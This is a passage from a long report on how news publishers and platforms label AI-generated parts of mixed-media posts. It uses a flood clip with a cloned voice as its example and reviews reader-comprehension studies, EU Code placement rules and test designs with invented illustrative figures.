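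Rijsbosch and colleagues found that, by August 2026, YouTube was the only one of the four platforms with labels that explicitly highlight synthetic audio. They left those labels out of their counts, so the audit doesn't show how often a synthetic voice gets one.

The platforms' disclosure rules for uploaders don't match the labels that viewers see. Instagram requires creators to label photorealistic video and "realistic-sounding audio", so its rule plainly covers the cloned voice, but viewers can't learn from the "AI info" label that the voice is cloned. YouTube's rule, in the short form that Rijsbosch and colleagues quote, covers using AI to alter or generate "photorealistic content". Read literally, that doesn't include a real picture with a synthetic voice, even though YouTube is the platform with labels for audio. A publisher that wants viewers to know about the voice can't rely on the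 platform to request that information at upload or to display it, and would do well to disclose it in the video itself.

The Commission also gives an example that is more specific than its "modified" icon. Its page shows how the basic icon could be used on a deepfake video, with the text "voices generated with" followed by the letters "AI". That label would be almost right for the soundtrack of the flood clip, and the icon is free and official. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, also points out that a publisher can combine the basic icon with its own text, or with a second layer that describes how AI was involved and where.

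The music business has gone further towards routinely labelling which parts were made with AI. DDEX, a body that sets data standards for the industry, has developed a format in which record labels and distributors can declare where a recording used AI. Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would show these declarations in its song credits, with vocals, instruments and post-production listed separately. Apple Music's scheme separates the track from its artwork, so a band that played every note can disclose AI-generated cover art without casting doubt on the playing.

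Credits suit this job because listeners already expect them to name a different person for each role, so AI can be listed under the role it filled. They also have weaknesses that would carry over to news. Whoever supplies the recording fills them in, so their accuracy depends on the supplier's honesty. "AI vocals" could mean an invented singer, a clone of a famous one, or a real performance that software has changed into another voice. Listeners also have to open the credits to see them, which would not meet the EU Code's placement rules for deepfakes, because those require a label that people recognise without tapping anything.

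A news site could use the same format but put the label where viewers can easily see it. For example, "Footage: local resident. Voice: AI. Caption: AI." covers all three parts in seven words and includes the source of the authentic footage.

### Saying what AI did to the part

Suppose a site posts a video of a woman describing a flood and labels it "Voice generated by AI". The label is true whether the site invented her statement, translated it, or re-recorded her exact words because the wind had drowned them out. How much a viewer can learn about the flood depends greatly on which of these the site did. Viewers can tell only if the label says what the AI was used for, for example "AI voice reading a translation of her words".

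Naming the operation can also explain why the publisher used AI. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reminded the EU working group that protecting someone's privacy is a legitimate use of generative AI. If the site had erased a number plate from the footage, "Footage modified by AI" would invite suspicion that it had tampered with the water, whereas "Number plate removed with AI" would not, at least among viewers who believed the label.

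A site can write such a label only if it keeps a record while it works. An editor who receives a finished clip from a freelancer may know that the voice is synthetic but not who produced the translation or whether anybody checked it. The nearest thing to such a record now in use is Content Credentials, a form of signed metadata based on an industry standard called C2PA, which can list the edits made to a file. But the list contains only the steps that the software recorded, and someone still has to put them into words.

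### How much precision a publisher can support

The more parts a label names, the more likely it is to be wrong about at least one of them. If the site's records are right about any given part 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a label covering three parts will be completely right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). A label that says only "AI" would still be true despite most of those errors, because it requires only that AI made some part of the message.

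Someone who has only the finished item faces a much higher risk. Rijsbosch and colleagues had pairs of researchers, all experienced with AI-generated material, sort about 450 posts into four groups: visuals fully generated or manipulated by AI, visuals partly so, visuals with no signs of AI, and unclear cases. The pairs agreed on 83% of the posts and had to discuss the rest. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The researchers used sound only as supporting evidence because it was too hard to assess consistently across languages. By this method, they would probably have classed the flood clip, whose footage was authentic, as showing no signs of AI.

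A platform that hasn't heard from the publisher is in the same position as those researchers, and at that scale it can make frequent mistakes. Sekwenz cites an analysis of TikTok's COVID-19 warning labels in which 37.3% of the videos examined carried a warning although their content was benign. Sekwenz also warns that a false label may lead to demotion, removal or damage to someone's reputation. In decisions about "synthetic media" up to April 2026, platforms reported roughly 130 million removals and 1.4 million labels to an EU database. Those figures don't show that platforms removed the content because it was synthetic, or how often they label content without reporting it, but they are a reason to be careful before classifying an authentic recording as synthetic.

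The reassuring words on a precise label may be the riskiest. A publisher who discloses that a video's voice is AI-generated will want to add that the footage is original, because viewers may otherwise doubt it too. But "footage original" is a guarantee. If someone on the staff had erased a number plate and forgotten to mention it, the publisher would be vouching for an altered picture, which is worse than saying nothing about the footage. "Footage: local resident" claims less and is easier to defend.

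Precise labels make errors easier to correct. Sekwenz argues that people can only challenge a label if they know which elements were identified as generated or manipulated. If a site wrongly put "Voice generated by AI" on a clip of a woman's real voice, she could dispute it with her original recording. The label "AI info" would be much harder to dispute, because it doesn't specify what she is supposed to have done.

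A label can name the synthetic part briefly, which matters because the usual objection to detailed labels is that nobody reads them. "Voice generated by AI" is four words, while YouTube's vaguer sentence is nine. PPC Land mentions 2026 research, cited in a practitioner's guide, in which long disclosures did worse on reader trust than brief ones. But those long disclosures named tools and described human oversight, and viewers don't need those details to know which part is synthetic. Lower trust also doesn't prove that readers were confused.

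Some works have too many AI-generated parts to list on the opening screen, such as a documentary with 30 synthetic passages. The opening screen should then name the kind of material that viewers would otherwise take as evidence, such as "Some voices generated by AI". The full list should be one tap away, and each passage should be labelled as it plays. AlgoSoc's submission suggests that audio, text and video may each need a different design, so a publisher shouldn't expect one template to work for all three.

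How specific the label should be therefore depends on who writes it. The news site knows that the voice and the caption are synthetic, so it has little excuse for a label that says only "AI". A platform that has found only a signal in the file doesn't know which part the signal refers to, so it should state what it found and where the information came from. YouTube already does some of this, with notes such as "Info from OpenAI" in some of its descriptions. A label such as "File contains a record of AI editing, extent unknown" would have described the photographers' retouched pictures more fairly than "Made with AI".

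## Testing what readers take the label to mean

Readers can misunderstand an accurate label, and its publisher won't know unless somebody asks them what it means. The news site knows that "AI" on the flood clip refers to the voice and the caption, but a reader has to guess. Most research on these guesses concerns written news with one label for the whole item, so it shows much more about how people understand words such as "generated" and "assisted" than about whether they can tell which part of a video the words apply to.

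### Which terms people connect with AI

In 2023 Epstein, Fang and colleagues surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each person received one of nine terms, read descriptions of 20 kinds of content, and decided which ones the term applied to. Eastwood summarises the results in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* People connected "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They connected "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. They didn't connect "edited", "synthetic" or "not real" closely with either category.

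Adding "AI" to "manipulated" therefore made readers take the word to describe how the content was made rather than to signal deception. On the flood clip, "Voice manipulated" would sound like an accusation, while "Voice generated by AI" would describe the process. This survey suggests that the public would not reliably understand "synthetic voice", though the term may be natural to specialists.

The results were similar across age groups, levels of education and familiarity with AI, but not across languages. Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, whereas the word suggests automation in English, Portuguese and Spanish. A publisher that translates its labels needs to test each translation.

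The survey gave people a description of the content and asked whether a term fitted it. Readers of a label do the reverse, working out from the term how the content was made. Someone might understand that "AI generated" fits both a wholly generated video and a real video with a cloned voice, but still be unable to tell from the label which kind they are watching.

### What people think "AI-generated" covers

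Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested how readers interpret the term "AI-generated". In their second experiment, about 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom saw ten headlines with pictures, laid out like Facebook posts. People wrote some of the headlines, and ChatGPT wrote the others from the text of existing articles. One group saw no labels. The other four groups saw the label "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence" on every AI-written headline. Three of these four groups each received a different definition of "AI-generated", and the fourth received none.

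Participants used six-point scales to rate each headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it. The table compares the combined ratings of the AI-written headlines with those from the group that saw no labels.

| Definition that readers received | Change in ratings (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.03) |
| Weak: a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No significant change |
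| Medium: a journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No significant change |
| Strong: AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 (−0.16 to −0.01) |

Readers given no definition reacted almost exactly like readers given the strong definition. The two groups differed by 0.02 points, well within chance. Altay and Gilardi concluded that people who see "AI-generated" without an explanation assume full automation.

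This reasoning is indirect, since two groups can lower their ratings equally for different reasons. The researchers therefore also asked participants what they thought the label meant on headlines in general. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, people who had received no definition rated "AI wrote the whole article" 5.11 on average. They rated "AI selected the topic of the article" only 3.29, so on average they leaned against that part of the strong definition. These answers are better evidence that they assumed AI had done all the writing than that they assumed nobody had supervised it.

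Even this was over-extension, because readers tended to think such a label meant AI had written the whole article, when ChatGPT had written only a headline and an opening sentence. The word "Text" in the label didn't prevent the mistake, since a headline and an article are both text. "Headline written by AI" would have been more exact. Readers weren't asked about the pictures beside the headlines, so the experiment doesn't show whether "Text" stopped them from doubting those too.

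The weak and medium definitions removed the measurable loss in ratings, which suggests that a sentence of explanation can correct the assumption. But participants had to answer a question about their definition and then saw it again before they started, whereas people who see a label in a feed get no such preparation. The results also may not hold in other countries. Altay and Gilardi point out that, in the 2023 survey, Americans expected to feel negatively about people who posted AI-generated content, while Mexicans and Brazilians expected to feel positively.

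Some readers assume much less automation. *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Bien-Aimé, Wu and colleagues in which 269 American adults read the same Associated Press story about the safety of the sweetener aspartame (University of Kansas, *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved*). The byline credited a staff writer alone, a staff writer with an AI "tool", "assistance" or "collaboration", or AI alone. Participants explained in their own words what they took the byline to mean.

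Many of those who saw "by AI" assumed a person had been involved. Across the bylines, some readers thought AI had written most of the story and an editor had tidied it up, while others thought a journalist had written it and used AI to check facts or improve the wording. Some people who saw only "staff writer", with no name, suspected the publisher of hiding AI's involvement. The study shows that people who read the same byline can imagine quite different divisions of labour, but Dolan doesn't say how many people held each view, so it's unclear how common the assumption of full automation is.

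*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) found the same variety among 1,641 people. They read human-written texts that the researchers had attributed to a person, a person with AI assistance or an AI. Participants gave five main interpretations of "AI-generated" and "with AI assistance". These differed in when the person and the AI handed work to each other, and in which existing technology people compared the AI to.

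### Words and numbers for partial involvement

Publishers often use a milder word when AI did only some of the work. An experiment published in *Journalism* in 2026 compared the labels "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "AI-influenced". Its 415 American participants read a story of about 120 words on a fashion trend, presented as coming from either Reuters or a company blog. One of the three labels appeared near the headline, and a footnote explained AI's role.

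On a seven-point scale, readers rated the message's credibility at an average of 5.03 when the label read "influenced", 4.41 when it read "assisted" and 3.85 when it read "generated". The label did not significantly affect how credible they found the source. Since the story hardly varied, readers evidently don't treat the three words as synonyms.

The researchers measured credibility but did not ask readers what they thought the AI had done. Readers may have rated "influenced" above "assisted" without being able to explain the difference, or the footnote may have explained it for them. The results also leave out 53 people, about 11% of those recruited, who couldn't identify the label they had seen, so the results describe only readers who had noticed it.

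The researchers advise choosing the word that accurately describes what AI did. "AI-influenced" did the least damage to credibility, but a publisher that used it for everything would mislead viewers of the flood clip about its voice, which is wholly synthetic.

Word order also affects what readers take a label to mean. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants read online comments attributed to different combinations of people and AI. They often described comments credited to a "human with AI assistance" as human writing that AI had polished, or, in one participant's words, "human opinions that have been lightly polished".

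Percentages aren't necessarily clearer than words. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one reader of a text that was 20% AI-written described it as "from an AI". Another guessed that AI had "handled some of the more technical parts". Neither could tell from the percentage which parts AI had written, so the first attributed the whole text to AI and the second had to guess. These are individual comments, so they don't show how often readers do this.

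### Four ways of showing who did what

If a word or a percentage leaves readers unsure, a publisher could show in more detail how the work was divided between people and AI. In *More Human or More AI?*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) collected 69 ideas from design sessions with ten designers and design researchers, then built and tested four of them.

| Design | What the reader sees | What readers thought of it | Error it seemed to encourage |
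|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | A statement of which AI model the journalist used and what each contributed | Poor at showing the steps | None detected |
| Role-based timeline | Person and robot icons in the order in which they worked, with short explanations | Clear and easy to understand | Overestimating AI's share of mostly human articles |
| Task-based timeline | Five stages of producing an article, with a sparkle symbol for AI and more detail on hovering | Clear and good at showing the steps | Overestimating the human share of mostly AI articles |
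| Chatbot | A menu of ready-made questions about what the AI and the journalist did | Most informative, but hardest to understand | None detected |

The researchers prepared two versions of each of two BBC articles. For the mostly human version, ChatGPT wrote a headline and made small style changes to the original text. For the mostly AI version, it wrote a 400-word article from the headline alone. Each of the 32 readers, aged 22 to 72, saw both versions of both articles with all four designs, for a total of 16 trials in about an hour. In each trial, they read the article, saw the disclosure appear beneath it, and then judged how much of the work was human.

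With every design, readers usually recognised whether an article was mostly human or mostly AI. But the role-based timeline made AI's part in the mostly human articles seem larger than it was. With this timeline, the odds of a reader giving an answer nearer the AI end of the scale were between 3.5 and 5 times as high as with each of the other designs. The timeline can give one icon to an AI that wrote a headline and one to a journalist who wrote an article, so their contributions look equal. One participant said it "gives you the idea that the roles are done half half".

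In both versions of the articles, the same timeline made readers think that AI had done more of the fact-checking, even though the instructions to ChatGPT didn't include checking facts.

A row of icons like this on the flood clip would cause a similar problem. One icon each for the footage, the voice and the caption would show viewers one person and two robots, which might suggest that the clip was two-thirds artificial. The words "Footage: local resident" could easily fail to correct that first impression.

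The evidence against the task-based timeline is weaker. With mostly AI articles, the odds of an answer nearer the human end were 2.9 times as high with this timeline as with plain text, and 2.6 times as high as with the chatbot. The p-values for both differences are below 0.05, but the published 95% intervals, about 0.7 to 11 and 0.7 to 10, both include 1, which would mean no difference. The intervals are about as wide as they would be after a strict correction for comparing all eight combinations of design and article type, while the p-values come from a milder correction. Of the two timelines, only the role-based one has an effect that passes the stricter standard.

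For anyone testing a label, the most useful result is that a design readers find clear can still mislead them. Readers rated the role-based timeline clearer and easier to understand than plain text or the chatbot, but it produced the misreading for which the experiment found the strongest evidence. Asking people whether a label is clear can't replace asking them a question with a right answer. The same caution applies to the "clarity" reported in the EU's icon tests.

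Readers' preferences aren't a reliable guide either. Readers most often ranked the task-based timeline first, although nine of them hadn't realised that hovering over it would reveal more. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), about two-thirds of 40 readers preferred a detailed disclosure to a single line, even though only the detailed one lowered their trust.

Kusters and colleagues concluded that plain text was the least effective design for showing how people and AI had worked together. Readers rated it worst at showing the steps, and one complained that it looked "like a legal disclaimer". But the designs did not differ significantly in readers' ratings of how well they showed who had contributed what, and plain text didn't noticeably distort readers' answers about AI's share. Its poor rating for showing the steps is therefore a poor argument against a label such as "Voice generated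 by AI", which names one part and doesn't need to explain how an article went from idea to publication.

The eye-tracking evidence is limited, partly because only 20 readers produced usable recordings. They looked at the chatbot longest in total, which is unsurprising because they had to click through it. Individual eye pauses were longest on the role-based timeline. The researchers interpret the shorter pauses on plain text as a sign of scanning. But a long pause can mean interest, careful reading or difficulty, and readers still misjudged AI's share with the role-based timeline.

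The experiment's setup probably made the differences look smaller than they were. Each reader saw every version of an article four times, so from the second time on they could answer from memory of an earlier disclosure. Varying the order kept any one design from always coming first, but it didn't prevent this. The experiment also had no group that saw only "AI" or no disclosure at all, so it can compare the four designs with one another but can't show whether any of them works better than the labels now in use.

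### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people understand a label that names the synthetic part of a message combining audio, video and text. Kusters and colleagues used only written articles, and note that they left out audio, images and video. Zier and Diakopoulos wrote in *Labeling AI-Generated News Content* (2024) that nobody knew how much detail a label about the production process should give. This is still unknown for messages that combine media.

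In the closest study, *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) tested people editing images rather than their audience. They built Roop, an editing tool that records the history of each region of an image and displays it as a heat map. Twenty people edited images with AI suggestions, marked what they and the AI had contributed, and then looked at the map. The participants credited themselves with directing the changes and the AI with deciding the visual details. The map helped them remember what had happened but didn't always change whom they credited.

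An audience knows far less than these editors did, so we can't predict from the study how viewers would read such a map. But the study suggests avoiding the question "Who made this part?" If an editor tells an AI tool to erase a number plate, two people may agree about what happened, yet one may say the editor removed it and the other that the AI did. The question "Did a camera record this?" is easier to answer and to mark.

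### Asking about each part

A publisher can test how its own audience understands a label that names the AI-made parts of a clip. It should first record which parts AI made, then randomly assign people to see the clip with no label, with "Made with AI", or with "Voice and caption generated by AI". Each person should see only one version, so that nobody can learn from another label which parts AI made.

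An open question such as "What do you think the notice on this clip means?" should come first, because the later questions reveal that the parts may differ. Everyone then answers the two baseline questions, on whether a camera recorded the picture and whether the voice is the woman's own, and a third on whether a person wrote the caption. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". Altay and Gilardi also asked about seven uses of AI separately, and their participants gave different answers about writing and topic selection, which shows why a single question isn't enough.

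The test needs a "cannot tell" option because that is the correct answer for some labels. "Made with AI" doesn't specify which part of a clip is synthetic, so a careful reader relying on the label alone would choose "cannot tell" three times. That reader would have understood the label, despite learning very little about the clip from it. A test with only "yes" and "no" would force such readers to guess and would count many of their guesses as misunderstandings.

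The publisher should count over-extension separately from the opposite mistake, calling a synthetic part authentic. A longer label could reduce one error and increase the other, and a single score would not show this.

The three questions measure what people conclude about the clip, which may differ from how they read the label. A viewer may understand that the label covers only the voice and caption but doubt the footage because the water looks strange. The test should therefore also include the question "According to the notice, which parts did AI make?" If people answer this correctly but still doubt the footage, rewording the label probably won't help much.

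Researchers should also ask participants whether the river really rose two metres. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) found that incomplete or invalid provenance information lowered trust in content and its perceived accuracy, whether or not the content matched its claim. A participant who concludes from "Voice generated by AI" that the river never rose has confused how the message was made with whether it is true, but could still answer every question about the parts correctly.

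The test can end by asking people what the label said, but remembering it doesn't prove that they understood it. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) labelled videos of President Biden as deepfake or actual. Their 204 participants later recalled 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the actual videos correctly. Those labels covered whole clips. When a label covers only part of a clip, such as "Voice generated by AI", a viewer could remember the wording and still think it applied to the footage. People who can't remember the label should stay in the main results, because a real audience includes them too.

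The publisher also needs to vary which part is synthetic from clip to clip. If the voice is always the fake part, someone who always assumes the voice is fake will get a perfect score on that question. A second clip could combine generated footage with the woman's real voice, under the label "Picture generated by AI".

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people see the flood clip labelled "Made with AI", and another 100 see it labelled "Voice and caption generated by AI". These invented figures show what each group concludes about the authentic footage.

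| Label | Synthetic (wrong) | Authentic (right) | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Made with AI" | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| "Voice and caption generated by AI" | 25 | 60 | 15 |

Over-extension is 60% under the generic label and 25% under the part-naming one, a difference of 35 percentage points. The uncertainty in that difference, its standard error, is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 100) = 0.065

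Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 22 to 48 points. Even at the lower end, the part-naming label would keep about one viewer in five from wrongly doubting the footage.

Without the "cannot tell" option, the 25 undecided people in the first group and the 15 in the second would have had to guess. If half of each had guessed "synthetic", their guesses would have inflated the measured rates of over-extension to 72.5% and 32.5%, and widened the difference between the labels to 40 points.

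Some of the remaining 25% might have called the footage synthetic even without a label. If 20% of a third group of 100 who see the clip unlabelled do so, the part-naming label has added only 5 points, with an interval from about −7 to 17. The test would then show that the part-naming label is better than the generic one, but not whether it still causes some over-extension. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 530 people per group.

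Counting how many people get all three parts right is also useful. Someone who guesses "yes" or "no" at random has a one-in-two chance on each part, so they have a 12.5% chance of getting all three right (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If 100 people guessed, anywhere from 6 to 19 of them could easily get perfect scores.

An average score across the parts can make viewers' understanding look much better than it is. A viewer who thinks AI made the entire flood clip is right about the voice and the caption and wrong only about the footage. If everyone in the group thought this, the average would be 67%, even though they had all over-extended the label.

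## Putting the label where it will be noticed

Researchers make sure that participants in a comprehension test read the label, but people browsing a feed scroll past labels, watch with the sound off or listen without looking at the screen. Whoever labels the flood clip therefore has to decide where the label appears, how long it stays, whether it is an icon or words, and whether people see it, hear it or both.

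### How many viewers a visible label reaches

An advertising test suggests that even a prominent label can fail to inform many viewers. Marketing Dive reports that the research company MediaScience showed AI-generated advertising to 900 people in the United States, with one of four labels or with none. When a text label stayed on screen throughout, 49% knew that AI had made the ad, compared with 36% of those who saw no label. So of every 64 people who would otherwise have missed AI's involvement, the label informed only 13, or about one in five. Text shown for only the first three seconds worked nearly as well. An icon shown throughout worked barely better than no label, although participants liked that format best.

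MediaScience ran the test with an Australian university institute and MediaPet, its own AI video platform. This gave it a commercial interest in its main conclusion, that labels don't hurt ads. Its interest in the low awareness figure is less obvious. That figure doesn't separate viewers who missed the label from those who saw it and forgot it.

People need to believe a label as well as notice it. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 911 people to see social media posts with one of ten label designs or no label. The designs varied in sentiment (the tone of the label), icon and colour, position, and level of detail. Labels made people significantly more likely to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, and people trusted some designs more than others. The labels didn't significantly change whether people would like, comment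 on or share the posts.

Copying the best-trusted of the ten designs would be risky. Even with two options for each of the four features, there would be 16 combinations, more than the ten designs could cover, so a publisher can't necessarily tell from one design's success which feature was responsible. The groups were also small, at about 83 people each if the researchers divided participants evenly. On a yes-or-no question, two groups of that size would have to differ by about 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The four features are more useful as things for a publisher to vary in its own test.

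### Where platforms put AI disclosures

Many disclosures on social media platforms are placed where few people would look. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) audited the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. TikTok's official AI labels were visible as soon as the video appeared, both in the app and in a browser. But TikTok also let creators disclose AI use in a post's description or hashtags, and viewers often had to expand the description to find the disclosure.

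Instagram's label was harder to find. Its position varied from post to post, it was often hidden behind a second tap in the app, and it didn't appear at all on the website. One Instagram video showed invented street interviews with Iranians. Its creator had included the hashtag "#ai" in the description, but anyone who didn't expand the text saw only the first part, which began "EXCLUSIVE: Interviewing Iranians."

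Only about half of the TikTok posts with synthetic imagery had an AI label, and on Instagram only three of 13 did. About three in ten of the synthetic TikTok posts, counting repeats, mixed AI imagery with ordinary pictures or footage. The auditors largely left out AI voice-overs, so they probably would not have counted the flood clip as AI content.

A disclosure can also get lost when somebody reposts the content. The auditors found a synthetic clip of a huge explosion whose creator had disclosed the use of AI on the YouTube page but not in the video itself. Somebody reposted the clip on TikTok as real footage from Iran, without the disclosure. Text in the picture would have stayed with the clip unless the person reposting it had cropped it out or covered it.

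For *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 sighted people and 13 blind or low-vision people while they looked at posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Both groups often overlooked the platforms' own labels. They paid more attention to titles, descriptions, comments and other signals in the post, partly because these were more visible and familiar.

This finding is consistent with the audit's criticism of disclosures in descriptions. People read the beginning of a description, so a disclosure there has a good chance of reaching them, but one placed after a dozen hashtags does not. The interviews included only 28 people, so they can't establish how often users miss labels, but they do suggest that a news site shouldn't leave disclosure to the platform.

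### The EU's placement rules, part by part

The final EU Code rules out most of these hidden disclosures for companies that sign it. Under the European Commission's published text, the label must be there by the time people first encounter the content, and they must be able to recognise it immediately, without tapping anything or paying sustained attention. It must stay visible long enough for people to notice it under normal conditions. Signatories must embed it in the content or use an equivalent, such as an overlay that appears to be on the content. The law firm Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* advises companies that haven't signed to use the Code as a baseline.

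In a video, the label must appear at the beginning, again after any interruption such as an advertisement and, where possible, at regular intervals. The Code encourages signatories to keep it on screen throughout the video or throughout the synthetic segment. It doesn't specify a number of seconds or a minimum size, so publishers still have to find out what viewers notice.

The Code is unclear about whether the flood clip needs a spoken notice. It requires a visible label on a visual deepfake and makes a spoken one optional, but it requires both for an audio deepfake played on a device with a screen. The flood clip has a real picture and a synthetic voice, so either rule could apply. The Commission's table of icons, reproduced by the law firm Philip Lee, describes a video with AI-generated voices as a "deep fake video", which suggests that a visible label would be enough. Using both would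 satisfy either rule and reach more people.

A label for the AI voice may end up on the authentic footage, which needs no label. The Code suggests the top right corner of a video as a possible position. On the flood clip, the letters "AI" would then appear over the footage, the only part that AI didn't make.

Screenshots make this worse. The Code asks for repeated labels partly so that they survive in screenshots and short extracts. But a screenshot of the flood clip shows the real street without the voice, so the letters "AI" in the corner would make a genuine picture look synthetic. "Voice: AI" would still make sense there, because it clearly doesn't refer to the picture.

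An unreviewed caption needs a label too. The Code allows the label at the top of the text or near the headline, and lets publishers label only the AI-written passage. The site could begin the caption with "Written by AI:". Under the Code, a notice elsewhere in the interface may be enough for "single words or brief phrases", but the flood caption is a 12-word sentence, so it probably doesn't qualify.

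### Reaching people who can't see or hear the label

A purely visual notice about a synthetic voice doesn't reach blind listeners, the people who depend most on that voice. They can't see "Voice generated by AI" in the corner. They also can't see the flooded street, which would support what the voice is describing, or notice that the woman's lips don't match the English words. In interviews by Ide and colleagues, blind and low-vision participants relied mainly on sound and their existing assistive tools, which limited how well they could identify AI-generated content.

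A screen reader, which reads a page's text aloud, can read a label in the caption, but it generally can't read letters that an editor has drawn into the frames of a video. Embedding a label in the picture helps it survive reposting but doesn't make it accessible to blind users, who need it as text or audio. The Code requires signatories to meet EU accessibility law, and it lists audio descriptions and compatibility with screen readers among the ways to do so.

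A spoken notice has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reach people who watch with the sound off, or the d/Deaf viewers who could barely detect fake voices in the experiment by Pasternak and colleagues. The table shows which labels would reach people, depending on how they encounter the flood clip.

| How someone encounters the clip | Words in the picture throughout | Words at the start of the caption | Spoken notice at the start |
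|---|---|---|---|
| Watching with sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watching without sound | Yes | Yes | No |
| Listening with a screen reader | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting halfway through | Yes | Yes | No |
| Watching a repost with a new caption | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hearing only the soundtrack | No | No | Yes |
| Seeing a screenshot of the picture | Yes | No | No |

A label can be written in the picture, spoken aloud or written in the caption, and none of these works in every case. Words in the picture and a spoken notice together cover most cases, but a blind listener who starts halfway through would miss both, so the caption label is still useful.

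If a radio station uses only the soundtrack, the Code requires a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning, in plain language and in either English or the language of the recording. Longer recordings should include reminders where appropriate, and always after interruptions. The Code also mentions vibration alerts for people with hearing impairments.

Signatories may use a distinctive tone instead of words if they also teach the public what it means. A tone would be quicker, but it would be no more specific than a generic label unless listeners had learned a different tone for each part. "The voice you'll hear is an AI translation" takes about three seconds to say, which is short enough even for a 40-second clip. A voice other than the cloned woman's should say it. If the notice is in her cloned voice, the site makes her appear to say another sentence she never said, and listeners may think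 the notice is part of her account.

### What to show first and what to put behind a tap

A two-layer label shows a short notice immediately and gives more information to anyone who taps it. The Code requires only the letters "AI", so a site could comply by showing "AI" on the flood clip and telling only those who tap the label that it refers to the voice.

Readers who didn't tap would see only a generic label, with the over-extension that such labels invite. Most people might not tap. Participants in the interviews often missed the platforms' labels, and some readers in the experiment by Kusters and colleagues overlooked details that appeared only when they hovered.

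The first layer should therefore name the synthetic part. The second can identify who checked the translation and include the woman's original Portuguese recording, so that viewers who doubt the English version can listen to what she actually said.

### How to tell why a label failed

A label can fail because people don't notice it, or because they notice it but don't take in which part of the message it refers to. A publisher can tell these failures apart by asking viewers afterwards whether the post had a label and, if so, what it was about. The invented results below are for two labels about the voice in the flood clip, each shown to 100 people.

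| Label | Remembered a notice about AI | Remembered that it was about the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Large letters "AI", with "voice" in small print below | 60 | 26 |
| "Voice generated by AI" in small type for three seconds | 30 | 26 |

The labels did equally well in the final column, but they need different changes. Most people missed the second label, but 26 of the 30 who remembered it knew which part it referred to. The site should keep that label's wording, make it larger and show it for longer.

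Twice as many people remembered the first label, but only 26 of those 60 correctly said that it referred to the voice. That is a poor result, because about 20 would have chosen the voice by luck if all 60 had guessed between the voice, the picture and the caption. Leaving this label on screen for longer might only spread the misunderstanding. The site should make "voice" as prominent as "AI".

Some people will remember a notice that wasn't there, especially if they have seen many AI labels elsewhere. The publisher should therefore ask the same questions of a group that saw the clip without a label. If 10 in 100 of them report a notice about AI, the 30 in 100 who reported the second label are much weaker evidence that people noticed it.

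Participants should see the clip among other posts, on their own phones if possible, without knowing that the test is about labels. The publisher should record whether each participant had the sound on. If only 35% of participants could have heard a spoken notice and 30% remember it, the notice may be working well.

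## Measuring what the label does to belief in the labelled message

Even people who notice and understand the label on the flood clip may take it to mean that the river never rose. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues that visible labels invite this confusion. Experiments can test that claim, but most used only some of the posts needed for a full answer.

### Why a test needs four kinds of post

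A complete test crosses true and false claims with real and synthetic media. For the flood story, that means four posts.

| | Real footage | AI-generated footage |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | The woman's street, captioned with the right town | An invented street, captioned with a town that did flood |
| False claim | The woman's street, captioned with a town that stayed dry | An invented street, captioned with a town that stayed dry |

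Suppose a viewer believes every unlabelled post and rejects every labelled one, without considering the claims. In a test with ten true posts using real footage and ten false posts using AI footage, this viewer scores 20 out of 20. If the researchers add ten true posts with AI footage and ten false posts with real footage, the viewer scores 20 out of 40, no better than guessing.

A test of labels needs both true and false claims, each shown with AI footage and with real footage. True claims on AI footage show how much the label reduces belief in an honest publisher's message, while false ones show whether it protects people from being misled. False claims on real footage are needed to test whether a missing label makes people trust old photographs with misleading captions, and true claims on real footage to test whether labelling damages trust in ordinary reporting. The test also needs a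 group that sees no labels anywhere, because labels on some posts can change how people judge the rest.

Even with all four, a fall in belief can be justified. If AI made a picture captioned "Main Street this morning", the viewer has lost the only evidence for the caption's claim and should believe it less. If the caption reports a reading from the town's river gauge and the picture only illustrates it, the label gives no reason to doubt the reading.

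### Process labels and harm labels on misleading pictures

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that describe how a picture was made with labels that warn of harm. The researchers ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. After an unrelated task, people rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

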